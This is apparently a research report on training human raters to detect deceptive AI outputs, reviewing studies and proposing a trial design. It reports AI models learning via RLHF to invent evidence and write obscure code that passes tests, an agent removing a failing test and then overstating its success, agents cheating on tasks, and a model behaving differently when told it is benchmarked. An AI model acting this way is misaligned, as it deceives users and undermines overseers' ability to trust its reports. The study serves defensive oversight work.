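| Bad News players, fake posts | 3.14 | 2.64 | 2.90 |
| Bad News players, real posts | 4.62 | 4.23 | 4.60 |
| Bad News players, difference | 1.48 | 1.59 | 1.70 |
| Tetris players, fake posts | 3.41 | 3.34 | 3.32 |
| Tetris players, real posts | 4.69 | 4.57 | 4.52 |
| Tetris players, difference | 1.28 | 1.23 | 1.20 |

Playing Bad News made people trust both real and fake posts less. Over the next two months, their trust in both rose again, and the difference between the two grew slightly, though that increase could easily be due to chance. The players therefore seem to have lost suspicion rather than skill at telling real posts from fake ones. However, the study had only 54 players and three real posts, and the researchers consider their measure of real news unreliable for that reason.

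In the first experiment, where people took regular tests, players still trusted real posts less after three months than before the game (5.18, down from 5.71). Tetris players' trust also fell, from 5.85 to 5.47, so repeated testing may itself make people warier.

A follow-up of Bad Vaxx suggests that discernment can fade too. Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2022) describe it in *Reports on Task WP2.2 (inoculation and diffusion)*, written for a European project on vaccine misinformation. Participants played the version in which they fight misinformation, with an added feedback exercise. Each person then took one test on a randomly chosen day within the next month. Players' discernment scores were 0.76 standard deviations above the control group's during the first 10 days, 0.28 between days 11 and 20, and 0.31 between days 21 and 30. Only the first difference was significant.

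The first figure is imprecise, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 1.47, because the analysis seems to include fewer than 50 people. It is also an average over days 0 to 10, so it doesn't show that the effect lasted to day 10. People who played the game again after 10 days scored 0.43 above the control group between days 11 and 20, and 1.13 above it between days 21 and 30. The second session probably helped, but an effect that grows well beyond its original size is more likely to reflect the small sample than a real improvement.

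### Memory and motivation

Researchers disagree about what makes inoculation last. In the traditional account, a warning makes people feel threatened, which motivates them to defend themselves, so reminding them of the threat should renew the effect. In a memory account, people resist manipulation for as long as they remember the lesson, so repeating the lesson should help more. Maertens and colleagues combine the two in their memory-motivation model, in which motivation helps people learn and remember the training, but memory mainly determines how long the benefit lasts.

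To test the model, they gave people a 12-question quiz on the training and asked how motivated they felt to resist misinformation. In all three formats, people who remembered more tended to do better. Among Bad News players, motivation was related to ratings of misinformation only through its link with memory. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* reports a similar pattern for another game, played over five days. Knowledge of persuasion helped explain why players became better at recognising misinformation, but feeling threatened did not. That improvement had also disappeared by the follow-up.

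These links are correlations. Careful people may both remember the training better and judge posts better, without one causing the other. The boosters are a stronger test because the researchers assigned them at random. The next table compares people who had a booster with people who had only the original training, again in standard deviations. For the videos, the last column is the difference between the two groups' advantages over the control group.

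| Booster | Gain in memory | Gain in resisting or detecting misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Same text again | 0.74 | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Short version of Bad News | 0.54 | No significant benefit |
| Same video again | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Video repeating only the lesson | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Video repeating only the threat | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.03 |

Four of the boosters improved memory, but only the video that repeated the lesson also clearly improved how well people judged posts. Watching the original video again improved memory slightly more than the lesson video did, but hardly changed how well people judged posts. Memory may therefore be necessary but not sufficient. The quiz may also have measured the wrong kind of memory. One question asked which example the video had used (a headline that changed "serious accident" to "horrific accident"). Someone can remember that example and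 still fail to notice emotional language in a new post.

The threat video raised people's motivation by only 0.02 standard deviations, so the experiment shows that the video failed to motivate people, not that motivation makes no difference. In the paper's *Peer Review File*, the inoculation researcher John Banas doubts that the video could have worked, because people also need some content to think about. Maertens and colleagues agreed and added the point to the paper. Whether or not motivation matters, telling raters again that models can deceive is unlikely to do much unless they also practise recognising how models do it.

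### Whether writing deceptions would make the lessons last

If memory determines how long training lasts, the generation effect should make training through production exercises last longer. Roozenbeek and colleagues similarly suggest that active inoculation may last longer because people who work out their own counterarguments are more mentally involved.

The Bad News results don't support this, since the game's effect was no longer significant after nine days. They don't refute it either, because players write very little and the experiment had no group that learned the same techniques in another way. In the 2021 experiment with Go Viral!, the game's benefit lasted longer than that of the infographics, but part of the lasting effect may have been the added suspicion.

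Right after the game, players in the Bad Vaxx follow-up wrote a message of at least 100 characters to protect other people from misleading information. Many mentioned emotional storytelling or conspiracy theories, so they could put at least part of the lesson into their own words. Their advantage in discernment still seems to have declined within weeks. Because every player wrote a message, the study can't show whether the advantage would have declined faster without the writing.

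Even a strong generation effect might help raters detect only some kinds of deception, because people remember the particular material they generate. A rater who invents an engineering survey for an answer about canals may remember that trick for months but forget the others. That memory would help only with answers that use a similar trick.

Repetition looks like a safer way to make training last than a longer first session. In one of the video experiments, a 30-second video worked about as well as a version lasting 1 minute 48 seconds, and Maertens and colleagues suggest spending resources on boosters instead of length. They predict in the *Peer Review File* that more than five boosters would make the effects last for many months. Nobody in their experiments had more than one, so they are extrapolating from memory research. When a reviewer objected to their calling 30 days "long-term",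 they replied that memory researchers use the term for anything longer than a few seconds.

The phishing experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest to a long-term test of writing itself, because the simulated attacks arrived weeks later. The writers did no better than the discussion group, so there was no sign that the effects of writing last longer than those of discussion.

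## Raters who write flawed AI answers on purpose

AI developers already pay people to write flawed answers, but usually to obtain data rather than to train the writers. In one well-documented project, OpenAI had contractors plant bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. Other researchers have had people write false claims for a game or argue for wrong answers in debates, and had the same people judge what others wrote. None of these projects tested how well the writers detected deception before and after writing it, so they don't show whether the practice improves detection. The errors people invent may also differ from the ones that models learn to make when developers train them to win raters' approval.

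### Planting bugs for CriticGPT

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out mistakes in computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) explain that they wanted planted errors, which are flaws added to an answer deliberately so that researchers know where they are. They wanted them because contractors often disagreed about which critique of a piece of code was best when nobody had established what was wrong with it.

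Each contractor added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's work. They could run an AI critic on the altered code, and the researchers asked them to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, even for the research team. The contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three written by AI and one made from their own description. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict such rankings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

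Like people who write practice phishing emails, the contractors had to invent the deception themselves. They also learned immediately whether it had fooled a critic, though the critic was a model rather than a person.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. For code with bugs that ChatGPT had introduced itself, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' in 63% of comparisons. CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs than the contractors did. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT alone.

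The contractors who reviewed code came from the same pool as those who planted bugs, so some had probably done both. McAleese and colleagues did not compare reviewers who had planted bugs with those who hadn't, so the reviewers' poor results don't show that planting bugs is useless as training. McAleese and colleagues attribute those results mainly to reviewers making fewer comments, but also to the difficulty of the bugs and reviewers' unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries. Practice at planting bugs might encourage reviewers to look harder, but it would not teach them an unfamiliar library.

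GPT-4 is now long out of date, and models do more of the work in later research. McAleese and colleagues proposed training models to plant the bugs, since these bugs might look more like a model's natural mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that trained models by having them argue against each other. In one of these, from 2026, the training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

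### Writing and judging claims in Fool Me Twice

In *Fool Me Twice*, Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues (2021) describe a game of the same name that they built at Google to collect difficult material for fact-checking software. Players alternate between writing claims and voting on them. When writing, they get a Wikipedia page and write a true or false claim about it that is likely to fool other players. When voting, they see two claims by other people and try to pick the false one before time runs out.

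A voter who finds the false claim immediately earns up to 120 points. That number falls as time passes and whenever the voter asks to see evidence. The claim writers collect the points that the voter loses, but they get nothing if the voter picks the wrong claim. They therefore do best with claims that take work to judge but that the evidence can settle. This stops them from winning with claims that nobody could check, but it also gives them no reason to practise deception that raters never catch, which is the kind that concerns developers most.

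The game has two other features that would suit a production exercise. Players write both true and false claims, and about half of the 12,968 claims in the final collection were true, so players don't get the one-sided practice that made people more suspicious in the short version of the Jordanian chatbot game. And because every pair contains exactly one false claim, general suspicion doesn't help voters. They chose correctly 79.6% of the time. AUC measures how often someone would pick the deceptive item from a pair, so this is roughly equivalent to an AUC of 0.80, although voters could consult evidence.

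Eisenschlos and colleagues examined 50 claims that had fooled both people and software. About a quarter depended on when something happened, and another quarter required a further inference, such as working out how two people were related. The writers of other claims had reworded the source heavily or steered readers towards irrelevant evidence. One claim said that animal hunts continued at the Colosseum until the 10th century, but the evidence mentions them only up to 523. This claim is much closer to the canal answer than a manipulative headline is, because it is mostly accurate, with one wrong detail.

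Eisenschlos and colleagues did not measure whether players became better voters, and practice at voting could have explained any improvement.

*FakeYou!* (2020), a competitive game that Abed and colleagues reviewed, pairs the roles similarly, using headlines for news pictures. In *Argotario* (2017), players write an argument containing an assigned type of fallacy and try to pass it off as sound, while others try to identify the fallacy.

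### People who argued for wrong answers

Some researchers hope to supervise advanced AI through debate, in which two models argue for different answers to a question and a judge who knows less than they do decides which is right. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested it with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges.

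The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and both could show the judge short quotations. In a second arrangement, called consultancy, the judge talked to one person, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges believed it 40% of the time.

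Participants learned the right answer after every session and met regularly to discuss tactics. One tip for dishonest consultants was to say that the story contained no evidence for the other answer. Judges learned to ask for the text around particular quotations, or for passages from parts of the story that the consultant had not mentioned. People who had practised deceiving therefore helped work out how to catch deceivers, which is the aim of a production exercise. But Michael and colleagues did not test whether arguing for wrong answers made anyone a better judge.

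The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that what people learn from human deceivers applies to models. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 was the dishonest consultant, compared with 60% when it was a person. Different tactics also worked against GPT-4. For example, judges could ask it to summarise the whole story, and it might give away the right answer. Newer models may not have this weakness.

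Debating experience might help evaluators, since competitive debaters often have to defend positions they don't hold. In the more recent *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI-written debates about detective stories and name the culprit. People who reported more debating experience were not reliably more accurate. This is weak evidence, because each person judged only one debate, which makes accuracy a very noisy measure.

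In most of the recent debate experiments, models do all the arguing and people only judge. Carro and colleagues found that reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single AI consultant did not help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged AI debates about COVID-19. These experiments measure how well people judge models' arguments, not whether writing such arguments would improve their judgement.

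### How training can teach models to mislead raters

Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers, the model can score higher by producing more wrong answers of that kind.

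Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, without instructing their models to deceive anyone. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF.

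For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on evaluations of similar answers and the other on users' comparisons of chatbots from a public website.

| Task | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
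| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but evaluators approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The hit rate in the first row, meaning the share of wrong outputs that evaluators flagged, fell from 59% to 35%. Evaluators in that row made more mistakes than they would have by guessing at random. Evaluators judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and ran slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

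The trained question-answering model got better at making up evidence. It supported one wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Its arguments were also more consistent, and their reasoning errors were subtler. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so evaluators relied more on running tests, which its faulty programs often passed. It also made fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators looked for first.

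The reward for programming explains how this could happen. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests of their own. The reward matched evaluators' verdicts almost as well as evaluators matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), which suggests it was a fair stand-in for human evaluation rather than a trap. When the researchers rewarded a model for being correct instead, its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

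These models were small even for 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the underlying problem persists. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which models trained to win debates judged by a weaker AI became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's errors. People also remain easy to influence. When Liu and colleagues had one side of a debate use manipulative styles such as jargon, padding and fallacies, verdicts shifted towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (margin of error 2.9 to 14.2). They told the models to use those styles, so the result doesn't show that training would produce them.

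### Why invented errors may be poor practice

Suppose a model makes two kinds of error equally often. Raters catch 90% of the first kind and 20% of the second, so they catch 55% overall. RLHF rewards the second kind more often, because raters approve 80% of those errors and only 10% of the first kind. As training continues, the model makes fewer errors of the first kind, and the overall catch rate falls towards 20% even though the raters' skill hasn't changed.

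A rater who has to invent an error will probably choose a kind they already look for, because they don't know about the kinds they overlook. Practice that raised the catch rate for these familiar errors from 90% to 95% would make almost no difference once the model had largely stopped making them.

This argument has limits because raters don't all overlook the same things. A writer who learned which deceptions had fooled colleagues would discover some of those colleagues' blind spots. People would also think of some of the tactics that models learn. The invented statistics about publishing are much like the invented survey in the canal answer. The unreadable programs are a better example of something a rater might never try, since a person who plants a bug in clear code has no particular reason to make the rest confusing.

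Tests of software detectors give mixed evidence about whether planted errors are good preparation for natural ones. A probe is a small program that looks for signs of bad output in a model's internal activity. One probe achieved an AUC of 99.3% on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. Wen and colleagues later tried a probe of the same type on models that had learned through RLHF to mislead people, and it did little better than guessing.

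CriticGPT's results are more encouraging. It learned mostly from planted bugs, yet it was better at finding ChatGPT's natural bugs than a comparable model trained on ordinary ChatGPT data. It also found problems outside programming. OpenAI ran it on training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, then asked people to review the ones it flagged. Reviewers who saw its critiques found a serious fault in 24% of these. A second contractor working without critiques rated "flawless" answers that poorly 6% of the time. However, CriticGPT also learned not to report many types of error that contractors had rarely planted. People may not learn as software does, but a rater who practises on a narrow set of deceptions could plausibly develop the same gaps.

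McAleese and colleagues found that the planted bugs were more serious and harder to spot than ChatGPT's natural ones. This doesn't establish that planted bugs make good practice, because the natural bugs in the comparison were ones that a rater had already caught. The comparison leaves out the bugs that nobody had caught, which raters most need to learn about.

A planted error also has a definite location, unlike the flaws in some bad arguments. Michael and colleagues summarise OpenAI's earlier debates between people about physics puzzles, in which dishonest debaters could build long arguments. Both sides knew that such an argument was wrong, but neither could say with confidence which step was at fault. Practice at inserting a single false detail would not prepare a rater for arguments like these.

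### False claims about a model's own actions

Suppose the canal answer comes from an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The agent reports that it found the 1987 survey in an engineering archive. The survey could be real, and everything about the canal could be correct, even though the agent never opened the archive. A rater who checks only the facts about the canal will find nothing wrong. To catch the deception, the rater has to compare the report with a record of what the agent did.

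Writing false answers gives people little practice at detecting when an agent misreports its own actions, because the writer changes claims about the world. Checking the two also takes different skills. Someone can use a library to check a false claim about a canal, but only the agent's record can show whether it searched an archive. A convincing report may contain no suspicious wording.

The human consultancies are a partial parallel to deception about a model's actions, because judges could not see the story and had to rely on the consultant's account of it. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent could quote that evidence. Access to the record of a model's actions may likewise help raters more than getting better at spotting lies.

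A model's account of its motives is even harder to check, but it can help to vary the situation and see whether the model's behavior changes, as Smith and colleagues describe. Suppose an agent says it wrote some code in an odd way for speed, but a rater suspects it was trying to create a security hole. A developer can change the surrounding program so that the same code would be harmless. If the agent then stops writing the code that way, its explanation was probably false. Practice at writing deceptions might help a rater think of such tests, though someone would still need to run them.

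### Using AI-made manipulation to train people

Models could supply examples of deception if raters can't invent the kinds that models will use. Under a proposal that AI safety researchers discussed on an online forum, developers would train a model to persuade people of both true and false statements. A second model would analyse the successful attempts and describe the techniques clearly enough for a person to recognise them. Developers would then teach people the techniques, test whether the lessons made them harder to manipulate, and train further models to detect the techniques. They would repeat the process for each new generation of models, so that people encountered new forms of manipulation before those models came into use.

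The proposal avoids the main weakness of invented errors, because the practice material would come from a model that had learned what convinces people. Researchers could also count how often models use each technique when lying and when telling the truth. An argument structure that is three times as common in lies as in truthful answers would be a useful warning sign.

The most serious objection is that the research would produce methods of manipulation that people could use on one another. One critic listed criminals, advertisers and politicians among those who should not have them, and compared the idea to experiments that make viruses more dangerous to study them. Teaching the public to resist a technique also reveals it, and nobody knows whether people learn to resist such techniques more easily than they learn to use them. Supporters can reply that mass deception is so useful that someone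 would develop these methods anyway. That reply is stronger for techniques that current models would soon discover on their own than for ones that only a dedicated effort would find.

Other objections concern whether the training would work. Some deceptions may depend so heavily on their context that people can't learn them in advance. In subjects such as philosophy, researchers often can't establish which statements are false, so they can't tell manipulation from good argument by checking whether people end up believing something false. If a model had information about which techniques its developers were looking for, it might switch to others, although these might be less effective.

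The most important question for raters is whether knowing a technique helps people resist it, and the debates about detective stories give conflicting hints. Only 30% of the people Liu and colleagues tested could say which side had used a manipulative style, and they had sided with it less often than the others had (48% against 63%). But the researchers asked about manipulation only after people had given their verdicts, and someone who has just sided with a debater may be reluctant to call that debater manipulative. People already familiar with the type of bias were no better at resisting it.

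## Setting up and testing a deception-writing exercise for raters and red teams

Researchers do not seem to have compared the effect of writing deceptive AI answers with that of simpler training for professional raters. A developer with several hundred raters could make this comparison by giving four groups equal time and testing them on real model outputs. The same trial would suit red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses. Whatever the result, real deceptions may be so rare that most answers raters flag are honest.

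### Four groups with equal time

All raters would start with the same ten-minute introduction, which explains model deception and warns that some answers may be deceptive. They would then spend the next 50 minutes on a randomly assigned activity.

| Group | Activity |
|---|---|
| Writing | Turn some correct AI answers into deceptive ones and reword others honestly |
| Reading | Read the writers' answers, with explanations of what is false and why it might fool someone |
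| Judging | Judge the writers' answers and learn after each one whether the verdict was right |
| Ordinary instructions | Study the usual guidelines and rate answers without feedback |

The most important comparison is between participants who write deceptive answers and participants who only read those same answers, because it tests whether inventing deceptions teaches more than seeing them. Writers should also produce honest answers, since practicing only on deceptions may make people more suspicious without improving their detection.

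Writers can learn from the judging group's verdicts which answers fooled people. They could work for 40 minutes and spend the last ten reviewing these verdicts a day or two later. The explanations given to the readers should include the same verdicts, so both groups know which tricks worked.

With equal time, readers would see more tricks than writers, because someone who writes three answers in 40 minutes could read a dozen in 50. The comparison is still fair to a developer, who pays for time. But if readers did better, the variety of tricks might be the reason. A follow-up trial could test this by giving each reader only one writer's answers.

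### What to put in the test

The test should use deceptions that models produced, because people who can spot deceptions written by a colleague may still miss a model's. It is hard to tell which outputs are deceptive and which are mistaken. AI agents are a good source because testers can check whether their reports are true against a record of their actions.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used a language model to search real coding sessions for agents that oversold their success. One agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user that it had converted the tests. An innocent slip is less likely here because the agent had already noted the removal when it wrote the report. Zhang found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 public sessions, or about 86. People would have to confirm each case, and only raters who can read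 code could judge them. For general knowledge, a developer could use answers from models that learned to mislead people during training, such as the models Wen and colleagues trained.

Each deceptive output should be paired with an honest one from the same model, on a similar task and of similar length, so that raters can't succeed by recognising a style. The test could also include some innocent errors, but these should not count in the main score, because a rater who flags one has done nothing wrong.

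To measure transfer, organisers must keep some kinds of deception out of the training. They could assign writers to invent sources or omit important facts, then test them on agents' false reports about their own actions. If writers chose their own tricks, organisers couldn't be sure that any kind of deception in the test was new to them.

Raters should score each answer for suspicion from 1 to 6 and then accept or flag it. The scores give an AUC, which should be the main result, and the flags give d′ and c.

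About half of the test answers should be deceptive. At a realistic base rate of 4%, a 48-answer test would contain only about two deceptions, too few to measure anyone's skill. But the higher rate will make raters look better than they are in ordinary work, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, studies have found lower detection when 2% of trials contain a target than when 50% do, and false alarms usually fall too.

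### When to test

Raters should take a test straight after the training, another after 10 days and a third after 30, since the effects of similar training tend to fade within weeks. Each test needs a different set of answers to judge, and organisers can vary the order of the sets between raters so that an easy set isn't mistaken for an improvement.

Taking a test immediately after training can itself make the training last longer. To measure this effect, organisers could have a random half of each group skip the immediate test and then compare the two halves on day 10, though this would halve the number of people with immediate results. They could also give a random half of each group a ten-minute booster after the second test and look for a benefit on day 30.

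### How many raters the trial needs

The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that if the training has an effect of a given size, the trial has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The two roles in Bad Vaxx improved discernment by 0.16 and 0.31 standard deviations compared with playing Tetris. Detecting the smaller effect takes about 615 people per group, or 2,460 across all four groups. Detecting the larger one takes about 165 per group, or 660 in total.

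Even 615 people may be too few. The difference between writing and reading could easily be smaller than the difference between either one and ordinary instructions, and detecting a difference of 0.14 would require about 800 people per group. Testing three comparisons also raises the risk of a false positive. The simplest correction increases the required number from 615 to about 820, but organisers can avoid this increase by naming one main comparison in advance.

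The trial should be large enough to detect the effect expected at the later tests. Suppose training has an effect of 0.31 on the first day and half of that by day 10. With 165 people per group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the first effect but only a 29% chance of detecting the second, so failing to find an effect on day 10 would be weak evidence that the training had worn off. Dropout lowers these chances further. If a quarter of the raters leave before the last test, organisers need to start with 820 per group to finish with 615.

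Having each rater judge more answers reduces the number of raters needed, because it makes each person's score more reliable. Airport security provides some relevant figures. Software at many airports adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screeners notice. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these images, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum. Reliability rose with the number of images as a standard formula predicts:

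new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × old reliability]

Here k is how many times longer the new test is. For the next table, we assume that people judge AI answers as consistently as they judge X-rays, that the effect of 0.16 came from a 12-item test (the length of the one in Bad Vaxx), and that training helps all raters about equally.

| Answers per test | Reliability | Raters needed per group |
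|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.22 | 615 |
| 48 | 0.53 | 255 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 190 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 135 |

Longer tests reduce the number of raters needed but slightly increase the total hours. At two minutes per answer, three 12-answer tests and an hour of training take 2.2 hours per person, or about 5,400 hours for 2,460 raters. With 48 answers per test, the total is about 5,900 hours for 1,020 raters. The longer test is better for a developer that has only 1,000 raters, and it gives a less crude AUC for each rater.

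The table levels off at 135 because raters differ from one another, and collecting more judgements from each rater doesn't remove those differences. An analyst who treated 100 judgements by one person as if they came from 100 people would greatly overstate the precision of the trial. If every deceptive answer used the same trick, the results would apply only to that trick, however many raters took part or judgements they made. Organisers should prepare several hundred answers and give each rater a random selection.

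A developer with few raters could train them all in stages, in random order, and use those still waiting as a comparison group. This would compare the exercise only with ordinary work, not with training based on reading or judging.

### What a low base rate does to the results

In a balanced test, catching more deceptions may seem well worth a few more false alarms, but deception can be much rarer in ordinary work. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

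If these were rates of deception, 410 of 10,000 runs would be deceptive at the higher rate and 80 at the lower. The table applies the hit and false-alarm rates of the hypothetical rater who became more suspicious but no more skilled after the exercise (60% and 20% before, 75% and 33% after). It also shows a rater whose skill did improve, with rates of 75% and 20% after the exercise.

| | Deceptive runs caught | Honest runs wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
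|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1% deceptive, before training | 246 | 1,918 | 11.4% |
| 4.1% deceptive, more suspicion | 308 | 3,165 | 8.9% |
| 4.1% deceptive, more skill | 308 | 1,918 | 13.8% |
| 0.8% deceptive, before training | 48 | 1,984 | 2.4% |
| 0.8% deceptive, more suspicion | 60 | 3,274 | 1.8% |
| 0.8% deceptive, more skill | 60 | 1,984 | 2.9% |

For each additional deception caught, the more suspicious rater wrongly flags about 20 more honest runs at the higher rate and about 107 more at the lower rate. If each flag takes ten minutes to check, an additional catch requires about 3.5 hours of checking at the higher rate and 18 hours at the lower one. That might be worthwhile if the deception concealed sabotage, but probably not if it concealed a skipped formatting check.

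Even the more skilled rater is wrong about most flags, and a second opinion helps more than the added skill. If another rater with a 60% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate reviews all 2,164 runs flagged before training at the higher rate, and the two make their mistakes independently, both will flag 148 deceptive runs and 384 honest ones. About 28% of the remaining flags are then correct, but the second rater has cleared 98 deceptive runs that the first had caught. Raters who share blind spots would benefit less.

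Cheating is an imperfect stand-in for deception, since an agent can cheat openly or misreport honest work. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. Whether that was deceptive depends on what the agent knew and its obligations to the user. Overselling is closer to deception. Zhang found severe overselling in only 0.1% of sessions at Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study, compared with 1.8% of the public sessions.

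The rates are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, scored 4.1%, for which Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls its own estimates of cheating lower bounds because the AI monitor that produces them may miss cases.

Models may behave differently in tests, too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in one environment, but in 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark. A developer should therefore estimate the base rate by having people closely examine a random sample of outputs from its own traffic.

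### Who writes and who judges

If writing deceptive outputs improves detection more than reading them does, every rater should write. Otherwise, a few skilled people could write better material for the rest to read. Skill or persistence at attacking models seems to vary widely. In one of Gray Swan's public contests, only 1,179 of 4,508 red teamers got past a model's safeguards even once. Red teamers are an obvious choice to write for raters, although someone who can make a model misbehave can't necessarily write a subtle falsehood.

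Writers should find out whether their answers fooled anyone, but a few verdicts give only a rough estimate of how convincing a single answer is. If three out of five readers accept a false answer, the share of all raters who would accept it could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. With 12 out of 20, the range is still 36% to 81%. Combining the verdicts on all the answers that use the same trick would cost less than recruiting more readers for each answer. Writers should also see the readers' reasons, because a comment such as "I checked the date but not the source" is more informative than a score.

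Rotating people between attacking and judging would let them apply what they learn in one role to the other. Red teamers who only attack may also forget what ordinary honest output looks like, and judging would remind them. The main risk is that raters will recognise their own tricks or those of close colleagues, which would raise their scores without making them better at detecting a model's deceptions. Organisers can reduce this risk by never testing people on material from their own group.

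Boosters take little time by comparison, since ten minutes a month adds up to two hours per rater per year. Each booster should revisit the lesson with new examples, preferably deceptions that raters have recently missed.

### Planted answers as a running check

After the trial, a developer could mix answers it knows to be deceptive or honest into raters' ordinary work. Airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of baggage for much the same reasons. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that the images show screeners threats more often, give them feedback they would otherwise lack, and let airports measure their performance.

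The airport data suggest that such scores are meaningful. Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who noticed more planted images also did better in the covert tests. But they found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images. A rater who catches 90% of planted deceptions will probably catch a smaller share of real ones.

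Scores for individual raters take a long time to become reliable. If a rater judges 50 answers each working day and 2% are planted deceptions, the rater needs about five months to see 100 deceptions. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, and reaching that level required 214 images on average. A rater would need about ten months to see that many planted deceptions at the same rate. A developer can track a group's average much sooner, but should be slow to reward or penalise individuals based on their scores.

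The check can also stop working as raters improve. Over the four years, screeners' average hit rate rose above 90%, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. Because nearly everyone was close to a perfect score, the test could no longer separate good screeners from very good ones. Some screeners may have come to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images as the average approaches 90%.

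Planted honest answers are just as necessary. The airport's system recorded no usable false-alarm rate, so its scores could not distinguish skilled screeners from those who simply flagged more bags. The feedback also needs care. Screeners who learn that a bag contains no planted image may wrongly conclude that it is safe, and a rater who learns that the developer did not plant a flagged answer might similarly assume that it is honest.

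Planted items may improve detection even if nobody looks at the scores. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a rare T or O among similar shapes. Adding trials that always contained a target, followed by feedback, helped the students find more targets without raising more false alarms. The benefit seems to have come from making targets feel less rare, not from the feedback alone.

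However, when every planted trial contained the same letter, the students became better at finding only that letter. Judging a long answer is very different from finding a letter, and false alarms were so rare in these experiments that a small increase would have been hard to see. Still, a developer that plants only invented sources may train raters to look for little else. It should vary the kinds of deception it plants and keep adding ones that it finds in real outputs.

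### Keeping planted falsehoods out of training data

A planted falsehood can affect a model if the developer trains it on the text itself, or if a rater approves the answer and so teaches the model that such answers earn rewards. Developers should exclude both the answers and their ratings from training. They could give each planted answer a unique code, store the answers apart from ordinary data, and search the training data for the codes before every run. Gray Swan similarly keeps its test items private so that they stay out of models' training data.

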